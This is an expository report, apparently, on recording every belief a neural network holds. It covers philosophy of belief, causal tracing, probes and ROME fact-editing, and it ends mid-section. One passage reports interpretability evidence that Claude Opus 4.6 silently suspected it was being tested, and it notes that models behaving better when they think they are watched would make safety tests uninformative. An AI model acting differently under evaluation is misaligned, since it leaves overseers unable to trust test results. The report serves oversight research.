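# Extracting the full set of beliefs a neural network holds

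## What it means to read a network's beliefs

A neural network that can answer questions about geography must carry geographical information somewhere inside it. Researchers have built tools that look for such information in the network itself, without relying on its answers. Most of these tools check one fact at a time, such as whether the network represents Paris as the capital of France. Extracting the full set of beliefs means recovering everything the network represents as true, including beliefs nobody thought to ask about, and preferably recording them while the network runs. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) named this goal thought logging in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

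Extracting all of a network's beliefs is a problem in interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what AI systems do in terms people can understand. Philosophers posed nearly the same problem about humans some fifty years earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Inside a language model

Most of the work concerns language models, networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Take the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model first splits it into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, so the vector at "is" can receive information from "Dallas". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Each layer adds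 its result to the vector it received, and researchers call the accumulated vector the residual stream. Chalmers estimates that it has over 10,000 numbers per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and "Austin" should have the highest.

A neural network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. The network computes the activations from each text, layer by layer and token by token, so any of them may change when the text changes.

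Getting to Austin seems to require a step that the sentence never mentions, that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for that step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a simplified stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", units that often match a recognisable concept, and traced which features drove which. Features for Dallas drove features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", pushed the model towards Austin. To check this in the original model, the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". So the model was using a representation of Texas, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. This example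 is one of the method's successes. The method gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even here they found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin running alongside the two-step route.

### Why a list of concepts is not enough

Suppose a researcher lists a model's active features as Dallas, Texas, capital and Austin. This is not yet a list of beliefs, because a belief is in a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence says and can be true or false. "Dallas is in Texas" is true, while "Texas" alone is neither true nor false. The four concepts fit "Austin is the capital of Texas" about as well as "Dallas, and not Austin, is the capital of Texas". The list alone doesn't show which of these the model believes, though in this case the model's answer does.

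In a more serious example from Chalmers, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and the difference matters to anyone responsible for it.

Even the whole proposition leaves out the stance one takes towards it, which philosophers call a propositional attitude. One can believe that it is hot outside, want it to be hot outside, or suppose for the sake of argument that it is. In Chalmers's lending example, a model may believe that members of some demographic group often fail to get loans, which could be accurate and useful, or it may have that outcome as a goal. A record of the proposition without the attitude would be the same in both cases.

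Belief also comes in degrees. Credence measures degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

In this report, a network believes a proposition if it represents the proposition as true and uses it as true. The second condition is needed because a network could carry information that never affects what it does. Much of the dispute over whether networks can have beliefs is about whether belief requires a mind or consciousness, and for most purposes here we can set that question aside. Chalmers does so by speaking of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require an inner life. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70.

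Some philosophers ask for more than this. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four conditions for a belief in a language model. States of the relevant kind should mostly be true, they should cohere with one another, they should work the same way across subject matters, and the model should use them in producing its output. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) worry that a state could meet all four and still be only what philosophers call acceptance, which is weaker than belief. A climber may treat a rope as frayed because a mistake would kill her, while thinking that the rope is probably fine. She accepts that it is frayed without believing it. To tell the two apart, one has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see which changes what she does. Friedman and Duede doubt that the usual classifiers for reading activations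 can make such a fine distinction. That seems right as far as it goes, and it is a reason to test a reading against behaviour in several settings before recording it as a belief.

### Active and stored beliefs

Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call a stored belief like this one dispositional, and an active belief, one in use at a given moment, occurrent. On Chalmers's account, a neural network's weights carry its stored beliefs and its activations carry its active ones. While a model translates a recipe, its belief that Austin is the capital of Texas is only stored in the weights, but it becomes active when the model processes the sentence about Dallas.

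Activations depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so the active belief can differ from the stored one. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced this in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They took factual questions that a model could answer correctly, put a false answer in the prompt ("The capital of France is New York"), and let the model reason in writing before answering. To see which answer dominated internally, they copied activations from each layer and each step of the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, with a neutral prompt that led the model to describe what it had received. Their score is the share of all the activations read whose descriptions contained the true answer, minus the share whose descriptions contained the false one, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

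Gemma-3 27B's median score was 0.45 when the prompt contained only the question. Adding a bare assertion of the false answer lowered it to −0.35. The score was −0.40 when the prompt credited the false answer to a reliable source such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and −0.22 when it credited an unreliable one such as an anonymous Reddit post. Mentioning the wrong answer in passing ("New York is a city") left the score at 0.34, which suggests that the drop came mostly from the false claim rather than the word itself. Llama-3 70B's scores shifted in the same direction but favored the true answer throughout. The researchers could also steer the model's final answer by amplifying one of the two answers in the activations, with success rates between 66.7% and 85.4%.

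The prompt experiments didn't change the weights, so a record of stored beliefs would have read "Paris" throughout, while a record of active ones would have shown New York getting stronger. The experiment can't settle whether Gemma believed that New York was the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count as a belief any concept representation that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true, so what they measured could be acceptance in Friedman and Duede's sense. They also had to name both candidate answers before they could count anything.

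### Karl and the chess player

*Radical Interpretation* (1974) poses the philosophical version of the problem. In it, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles, but nothing about his mind. The interpreter has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson, who gave radical interpretation its name, had allowed his interpreter only evidence from behaviour, while Lewis's could also use facts about what happens inside Karl.

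Lewis also said what form the answer should take. Each entry says that Karl believes (or desires), to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses in a given context. The sentence may come from our language or from Karl's. The context is there because a sentence such as "it is hot here" expresses different propositions in different places. For the running example, an entry might say that the model believes, to degree 0.95, at the token "is", what the English sentence "Dallas is in Texas" expresses. (The number is invented.)

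To get from particles to beliefs, Lewis relied on six principles, four of which mainly concern Karl's language. The Rationalization Principle, one of the other two, requires that the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. The other, the Principle of Charity, requires that the beliefs ascribed to him be the ones he ought to have, by our standards. Karl's history may have misled him, so Lewis held that a charitable interpreter should ascribe to him the errors we would have made with his evidence and training.

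Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts about Karl fix the facts about his mind, not to propose a practical task. The task is more practical for an artificial network, because engineers can inspect every weight and record every activation. Chalmers therefore restates the problem with computation in place of physics. A thought-logging system takes as input a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, perhaps with some facts about the network's surroundings, since what a state represents may depend on what it is connected to in the world. The system outputs a running list of the network's propositional attitudes.

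Chalmers's sample log has four lines and comes from an imaginary chess program. The program has the goal of winning the game. It judges, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. It then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. Chalmers would like later versions of the log to add reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and to add the internal mechanisms responsible. He accepts that a log can't list every attitude, since a system may have infinitely many, so he asks only for the most significant ones. Even so, he expected the work to take decades.

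One objection is that there may be nothing definite to log. The argument comes from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960), and *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) uses it against Chalmers. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might fit the same system equally well, even if the interpreter assumes that the system is rational, in which case the log would depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The objection is strongest against an interpreter who sees only behaviour. Someone who can replace Texas with California inside the model and get Sacramento has evidence that Davidson's interpreter never had, and that evidence rules out some of the competing interpretations, though not necessarily all. Lewis conceded that if the physical facts don't settle what Karl believes, nothing else will. An accurate log would have to mark such cases as unsettled.

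### Beliefs that nobody listed

A more practical difficulty is that causal tracing and supervised probes can report only propositions that a researcher has already picked. Causal tracing finds where a network holds a fact by disrupting and restoring its activations. Supervised probes are small classifiers trained to read a chosen piece of information from activations. Chalmers calls this limitation the problem of open-endedness, and he counts it against both methods as ways to produce a thought log.

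Safety researchers have particular reason to want a model's full set of beliefs, because the propositions they know to test for come from failures they have already imagined. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which would make a safety test uninformative. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 with a method that turns activations into free text. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions showed signs of suspicion on 16% of tests for destructive actions in coding, though the model never voiced it there. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary use of Claude. Nobody can check these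 figures against what the model believed, but the signs became rarer when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic, as one would expect if the method was picking up something real.

Researchers had some warning of that belief because models sometimes state it openly, and by now anyone can put it on a list. The same team also found a belief that would have been much harder to foresee. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or some other language. In one such transcript, the idea that the user was "really" a Russian speaker kept appearing in the text descriptions, even before the prompt had offered any plausible clue. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated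 into English but paired with replies still in the original language. By Lewis's Principle of Charity, the belief was even reasonable, since anyone who had learned from those pairs might well suspect the same.

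## Deciding what a complete record should contain

If a network believes that Dallas is in Texas, it arguably also believes that Dallas is in Texas or whales are fish. An "or" sentence is true when either half is true, so the second half can be anything. Chalmers makes the general point that a system that believes p arguably has a stored belief in p-or-q, for every q. Since there are infinitely many choices of q, even one belief would make the full list infinite.

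Even without "or", there are too many combinations of beliefs to list. Suppose a network has only 100 separate beliefs, and we combine them only with "and". Each belief is either in a given conjunction or out of it, which makes 2^100 combinations, about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer writing down a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

If belief comes in degrees, a network can believe each of 100 things without believing all of them together. A network with credence 0.99 in each of 100 unrelated propositions should have a credence of only 0.99^100, or about 0.37, in their conjunction, so it should think it likely that at least one is false. But this doesn't make the list of beliefs any shorter, because each conjunction now needs its own number. With a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.8 in q, the credence in p-and-q could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8 without breaking the laws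 of probability. Covering every combination of 100 propositions takes 2^100 − 1 numbers, unless we know something about how the propositions depend on one another.

### Salt and New York

The problem was first raised about people. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1975) considered whether a brain scientist could one day read a person's beliefs from something like sentences stored in the brain, and asked how much room the sentences would need. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had guessed that a machine could behave sensibly in ordinary situations with about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. Dennett thought these numbers were much too low. He knew that New York is larger than Boston, but also that it is not on the moon or in Venezuela, that salt is not sugar, that salt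 is good on potatoes, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. He was sure he could think of more than a thousand such things about salt alone, and salt was one of thousands of topics.

These examples are harder to dismiss than "Dallas is in Texas or whales are fish", which looks like a logician's trick. Dennett surely believed that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, though he had probably never thought about it before.

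A perfect list of the sentences a network stores would still leave out the skills needed to use them. Dennett found a similar difficulty in describing the brain's beliefs as a core library plus an "extrapolator-deducer", a mechanism that works out the rest on demand. To detect that "all cats are black" conflicts with "my cat is brown", the mechanism needs the information that black things aren't brown, and it has to select that information as relevant. If it stores such information as sentences in its own library, it needs a second mechanism to consult that library, and so on without end. So some of what the brain knows must take a form other than sentences. A child who adds correctly, for example, has in some sense grasped that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, but she may be unable to state this or even understand it when someone else does. Dennett asked whether it should count among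 her beliefs, a question that also arises for networks, and didn't think the answer was obvious.

Philosophers now call the contents of the library explicit beliefs and the easy consequences implicit ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets. She also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, although she stores none of these separately. On one common proposal, a belief is implicit if she could derive it swiftly from an explicit one. Swiftness is a matter of degree, so no sharp line separates what she implicitly believes from what she could merely work out. This distinction is independent of the one between active and stored beliefs, since her belief that there are eight planets is explicit whether or not she is thinking about it.

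Some patterns in behaviour don't come from stored representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although its programmers wrote no instruction to do so and none can be quickly derived from the instructions they did write. The habit emerges from the rest of the program. If a belief has to be a representation of a proposition, "I should get my queen out early" doesn't belong on a list of the program's beliefs. An opponent would still benefit from knowing about the habit, so even a complete list of beliefs may not explain everything a system does.

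### Ways to shorten the list

Besides keeping only the most significant attitudes, Chalmers mentions keeping only active ones or searching for all that meet some criterion. A fourth way to get a finite log, suggested by Dennett's library, is to record a base of explicit beliefs and let the reader derive the others.

Keeping only active beliefs gets rid of most of the junk. A model that is finishing the sentence about Dallas is presumably not using any proposition about whales. But this also leaves out everything the model believes but isn't using. Suppose a model learned the password to a company's payroll system from its training data, and nobody mentions payroll for a week. A log of that week's active beliefs won't contain the password. The list of active beliefs may also be long, because some representations may work more like maps than like sentences. A map of 50 cities fixes 1,225 distances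 between pairs of cities, and moving one city changes 49 of them. If a network uses something like this map, it is unclear how many of those distances belong in the log.

Keeping the most significant beliefs requires a measure of significance, and Chalmers doesn't specify one. A natural candidate is how much suppressing a belief would change the model's output. "Dallas is in Texas" would score high on a question about Dallas but zero on a question about salt, so a belief that decides what a model does next month can look negligible today. One could instead rank beliefs by how much people care about them, but the record would then depend on the overseers' expectations, which an open-ended record is meant to avoid. For example, few people would have ranked the model's belief about a user's native language near the top before early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 began answering English prompts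 in Russian.

A search with a broader criterion finds more of the beliefs that nobody anticipated. To ask "Does the model believe that the user is Russian?", someone must first think that the user might be Russian. Asking "What does the model believe about the user?" would reveal the same belief without that guess. Someone still has to choose the topic, though, and people don't search topics that haven't occurred to them. The search also needs a method that can answer such a broad question, and finding one is most of the original problem.

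A base is the shortest record, since 100 entries could stand in for 10^30. However, logic alone doesn't determine which base to write down. "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is in Texas" have exactly the same consequences as "Dallas is in Texas" and "Dallas is in Texas if and only if Austin is". To prefer the first pair, one has to show that the network stores the information that way. A reader who works out the consequences will also credit the network with too many beliefs. People who accept the axioms of arithmetic don't believe every theorem, and networks presumably miss consequences as well. One remedy is to count a consequence as a belief only if the network can derive it from the base with a limited amount of computation. For a language model, one fairly natural limit is what it can work out in a single pass through its layers, before it writes anything. This limit is still a choice,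 and a model that reasons in writing can work out much more than one pass allows.

A log of active beliefs combined with a base read from the weights seems most likely to catch beliefs that nobody anticipated. The payroll password could turn up in the base, and a mistaken belief about the current user, which exists only for one conversation, could turn up in the log. But any record can be complete only relative to a rule about what belongs in it, such as "every proposition the model uses in this pass". Without such a rule, nobody could estimate how many beliefs a method missed.

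### Information and use

Even with a rule about which beliefs to record, we still need a way to identify which of a network's states are beliefs. According to Chalmers, most theories explain what a mental state represents in terms of information, use, or both.

On the information criterion, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. Certain neurons in the visual system fire when an edge at a particular angle comes into view, so they represent edges at that angle. Researchers apply the same idea to an artificial network when they look for the inputs that make a unit active. On some theories, the relevant conditions are those of the environment in which the system evolved or learned, and on others, those of its present environment. The choice could change the log entry for the state behind Opus 4.6's apparent belief that an English-speaking user was really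 Russian. If that state correlated with Russian replies in training, then by the standard of its learning environment it wrongly represents the user as Russian. If we go by what activates it now, it might correctly represent some quirk in the wording of the prompt.

Under the use criterion, a state's effects are evidence of what it represents. If amplifying a unit makes a network produce text about cats, that is evidence that the unit represents cats. Researchers tested use in Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing Texas features with California features.

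A record that counted all the information in a network as belief would include too much. Dennett cites a discovery about locusts, whose nervous system carries an accurate signal about wing position. When experimenters replaced the signal with random input, the locust kept flying with the same rhythm. A scientist can read wing position from the signal, but the locust apparently does not use it. A probe can mislead in the same way, by reading information from a network's activations that the network does not use.

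Defining beliefs by use alone leads to a different kind of mistake, because it can count a concept as a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues chose a definition based on use because they saw no good way to separate what is true from what the model represents as true. In one of their tasks, the model read "The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen" and had to say what "it" referred to. The two competing "beliefs" were *bee* and *flower*, which are not propositions, although one can read them as short for "'it' refers to the bee" and "'it' refers to the flower". A concept can also become prominent because the model is denying it. The researchers averaged over all layers and steps so that such brief appearances would count for little. This helps if the denial is brief, but a thought log needs to record every negation correctly.

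Chalmers thinks information works well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. Requiring both before entering anything in the record seems sensible.

### Four standards for a belief

You can get a person to reveal her credence in a proposition by paying her according to its accuracy. For example, you could pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false, where x is the credence she announces. If her real credence is 0.7, announcing 0.7 earns her 79 cents on average, while announcing 1 earns her only 70. Whatever her real credence is, she earns the most on average by announcing it. But a language model can't collect the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. In *Standards for Belief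 Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for beliefs in the network's internal states. They count a state as belief-like to the extent that it meets their standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

*Accuracy* means that the states should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. This is close to the information criterion and to Lewis's Principle of Charity, except that Lewis asked for beliefs that were reasonable given the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein chose truth instead because it is much easier to check and because true beliefs do more to explain why a model performs well. The standard allows some false beliefs, such as the one about the Russian user.

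Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect a model's beliefs, judging common facts with over 80% accuracy. Their test statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance, so the probes had not found the model's belief about whether a statement was true. Negations are easy to add, but other properties that coincide with truth are harder to rule out. For example, on any list of well-established facts, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and easy to verify online".

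*Coherence* means that a method which finds a strong belief that Paris is in France should also find a strong disbelief that it isn't. The method should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" as for "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". The probes that broke down on negated sentences fail this standard too. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

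Dennett gives an example of how much coherence a belief requires. Suppose a scientist rewires Tom's brain to insert the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When a friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may realise that he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Either way, the scientist has failed to give him the belief. She would have to insert many related beliefs too, though Dennett allows in a footnote that Tom might make these up himself. For the same reason, we should be suspicious of an entry in a thought log that has no connection with any other entry.

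Coherence alone is not enough to show what a model takes to be true, because a set of false sentences can also be consistent. A state that marked which sentences would be true in some other possible world could satisfy every law of logic and probability without showing what the model takes to be true in this one.

*Uniformity* is the requirement that a single way of reading beliefs should work across subjects, from cities to numbers to job applicants. Many probes look for a direction in the space of activations along which true statements lie further than false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where this direction seemed to differ between plain statements about cities and negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity in the models of the time. They also admit that the standard is pragmatic, since it partly concerns what is useful to the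 people doing the reading. A network that tracked the truth about cities in one way and the truth about numbers in another would still have beliefs in some sense, but they would be harder to read. Failing this requirement therefore seems a weaker reason to leave something out of the record than failing the other three. Uniformity still matters a great deal in practice, because without it a probe trained on known facts gives no guidance about beliefs on other subjects.

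*Use* applies the criterion already described to truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher finds the state that seems to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and pushes it towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state as a belief. The state fails the test if the model still recommends the umbrella for the same reason as before.

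Most real cases are less clear, because what a model does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. The same true belief can help an honest model inform people or a dishonest one deceive them. Testing whether a model uses a belief therefore requires some idea of what the model is trying to do, which is another reason for a log to record goals alongside beliefs.

None of the standards covers change over time, which is a serious gap for a running record. In the usual theory of rational belief, when someone learns E, her new credence in a proposition should equal her old credence in it given E. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to demand anything like this of a model while training is changing its weights. They think it may be reasonable to demand some stability within a single conversation, but they leave the details open. If a log showed a model's belief that Dallas is in Texas disappearing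 and returning from one token to the next, we couldn't yet tell whether the belief or the extraction method was unstable.

### Do networks have beliefs at all?

Herrmann and Levinstein disagree with researchers who think the search for beliefs is misguided because a language model only predicts the next word. They argue that this confuses the goal of a system's training with how the system reaches it. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and humans still ended up tracking the truth about many things because doing so helped. Predicting text about Texas may likewise be easier for a network that represents where Dallas is. Chalmers adds that after word prediction, developers usually train models further, with rewards for true answers. A false belief is a good explanation when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. If the answer depends on the wording of the question,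 the record needs a way to mark that. Chalmers suggests treating such cases as "in-between believing", the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's term for people who have no definite belief either way.

Philosophers called eliminativists hold a more radical view, that nobody has beliefs, including humans. They expect science to drop belief just as it dropped phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. Chalmers is open to replacing "belief" and "desire" with better categories, but he doubts that we could explain people or AI systems without something close to models and goals. His concept of generalized propositional attitudes, which a system can have without having a mind, is meant to remain useful after such a change. These attitudes also don't have to be structured like sentences, so a mouse's internal map of places would qualify.

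The generalized notion answers the objection, but if even a thermostat has attitudes, showing that a language model has them isn't much of an achievement. The important question is whether attributing them tells us anything we couldn't have guessed, and that is an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single number from a model's outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and checked whether it helped predict how the model would respond to new prompts. It did for highly capable models, and predictability generally rose with capability, so describing these models in terms of belief is increasingly useful. This result supports making a record of a model's beliefs, but it doesn't show which internal state, if any, carries them.

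### Could two different records both be right?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, argues that Quine's worry about rival interpretations leaves two options. One is to give up interpretivism, the view that a system's beliefs are whatever the best interpretation of it attributes to it. The other is to find constraints strict enough to rule out all but one interpretation.

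Anyone who can inspect a system's internals can reasonably reject interpretivism. Dennett tells a story about Sam, an art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Perhaps Sam knows they are bad and is being loyal, or perhaps his love for his son makes him think they are good. He would deny the first explanation for the rest of his life, so nothing he does will show which is true. Most of us still feel that one of them is, and that a scientist who understood how Sam's brain stores beliefs might find out which. Dennett doubted that such brain reading was coherent, though he admitted that he couldn't prove it incoherent.

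Even examining a network's internals might not show whether it marks statements as true or as both true and easy to verify online. The two interpretations agree on every settled fact. To separate them, a researcher needs statements that are true but hard to verify, and those are the ones she is least likely to have answers for. Interventions can help if the two interpretations predict different effects, but they may not always do so. When they don't, the record should make a weaker claim that both interpretations support, such as that the model treats the statement as safe to repeat.

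There can also be more than one record because a network's beliefs may depend on facts outside it. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its seas looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. People there call this liquid "water". Two identical networks, one on each planet, would arguably hold different beliefs, and comparing their weights could not reveal the difference. Chalmers would either give the interpreter facts about the surroundings or write the entry in terms that don't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here". The second option will usually be enough for overseeing a model.

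### Are propositions the right unit?

The p-or-q problem also raises the objection that a thought log omits how a network reaches its answers. Two networks might both answer yes when asked whether Dallas is in Texas or Ohio. One has stored the sentence "Dallas is in Texas or Ohio", while the other has stored "Dallas is in Texas" and uses general machinery for "or" to get the answer. A simple thought log would give both networks the same entry. But if an engineer edits the second network to place Dallas in Utah, its answer should become no, while the first could still answer yes. A description of the networks' circuits would include the information needed to predict this difference, but the log does not.

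Chalmers accepts that such descriptions will often predict better, but he thinks the same behaviour can have several good explanations, and that one in terms of beliefs and goals gives reasons people can follow. Much of what an overseer wants to know is also propositional. An overseer can act on the statement "This model believes that it is being tested", while a diagram of attention layers is useful for oversight only once it leads to a statement of that kind.

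Still, the objection is right about the bare list, so the record should contain more. Logging reasons and mechanisms, as Chalmers proposes, would distinguish the two networks, because only the second network's entry would link back to "Dallas is in Texas". Real models may need both kinds of entry at once. For example, a good log of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas would show both the route through Texas and the shortcut.

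## Checking one fact at a time with causal tracing and probes

Suppose a researcher wants to add "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to a record of a network's beliefs. The network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but this shows only what it outputs. She also wants to know which internal state carries the fact and whether the network uses that state. Causal tracing and supervised probes can help answer these questions, one proposition at a time. Both methods are several years old and still in use, and their errors and the resources they require are well documented.

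### Three runs on one sentence

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model recalls a fact by comparing three kinds of run.

In the clean run, the researcher gives the network the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves every activation, along with the probability of "Paris". In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer processes them. This removes much of the information about what the sentence describes, so the probability of "Paris" falls. In the restored run, she adds the same noise but replaces the activation at one token and one layer with the clean one she saved, then runs the rest of the network as usual. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the network could use to produce its answer.

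The *indirect effect* (IE) of an activation is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

IE = P(Paris in the restored run) − P(Paris in the corrupted run)

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after restoring one activation. The indirect effect is then 0.40, out of a total loss of 0.85. The researcher repeats the restored run for every token and layer to map where the fact passes through the network.

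Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019, could complete correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring activations in the last layers at the final token had a large effect, as expected just before the model outputs its answer. A more surprising second peak appeared much earlier, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (here, "Tower"). Restoring a single activation there, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. The MLP layers seemed to contribute most of this effect. Restoring the output of one MLP layer did almost nothing, but restoring ten neighbouring ones brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

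The team proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject once the network has read the subject's full name, and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the sentence. Some traces looked different. When GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, its answer depended most on the word "Madame". The answer looks more like a guess from a French title than a stored fact about her, and a record of the model's beliefs should probably distinguish the two.

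### Moving the tower to Rome

If the middle MLP layers hold the fact, changing their weights should change it. Meng and colleagues tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector v, so that Wk = v. The key k\* for the Eiffel Tower is the pattern inside the layer when the network reads "Tower", averaged over several contexts. The researchers search for a value v\* that makes the network answer "Rome", and then replace W with

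W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the memory now returns "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, each of which edited a false fact into the model, the new answer became more likely than the old one 100.0% of the time after rounding, and 96.4% of the time on reworded prompts. The edits had little effect on similar subjects, for which the true answer was more likely than the false one on 75.4% of prompts, down from 78.1% before editing. The effects could extend well beyond the edited sentence. For example, after an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

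But the edit works in only one direction. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome*, found that the model behaved as though the tower had moved only when the prompt contained "Eiffel Tower". A prompt that began from Rome led to the Colosseum, and one that began from Paris still led to the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues had noted that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same sentence reversed need two separate edits. Thibodeau also found that the edits depended on particular words. Editing where "cheese" comes from changed the model's answers for some named cheeses but not for "fromage".

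If beliefs must be coherent, a network that places the tower in Rome or Paris depending on the prompt doesn't believe the tower is in Rome. It resembles Dennett's Tom, the only child who says he has an older brother in Cleveland. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) tested implanted facts more systematically. It checked whether a fact carried over to related problems several steps away, whether it survived direct challenge, and whether the network represented it in the same way as its genuine knowledge. Mechanical edits of this kind failed to implant facts deeply. Training the network on many generated documents that took the fact for granted often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

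### One fact or two?

ROME might have caused the one-way recall by changing too little, but ordinary training can also produce it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. They also asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

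The models understood the logic. When "A is B" appeared in the prompt, GPT-4 could easily infer "B is A". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the reversal failure to the order in which models read and predict text, and finds that training on both orders largely removes it. But better answers don't show that the network has merged the two directions into one belief. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies training methods that make models succeed in both directions, and in its measurements each fact still looks more like two separate entries than one.

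A record that listed only "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" would therefore overstate what GPT-4 could do with the fact. The entry has to either give the direction in which the model can recall the fact or mark the case as in-between believing. Testing both directions also doubles the number of checks.

### Does tracing find where the fact is?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success at the middle layers as support for their causal traces. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing results matched editing success for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at several layers. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work better at layers where the tracing effect is stronger.

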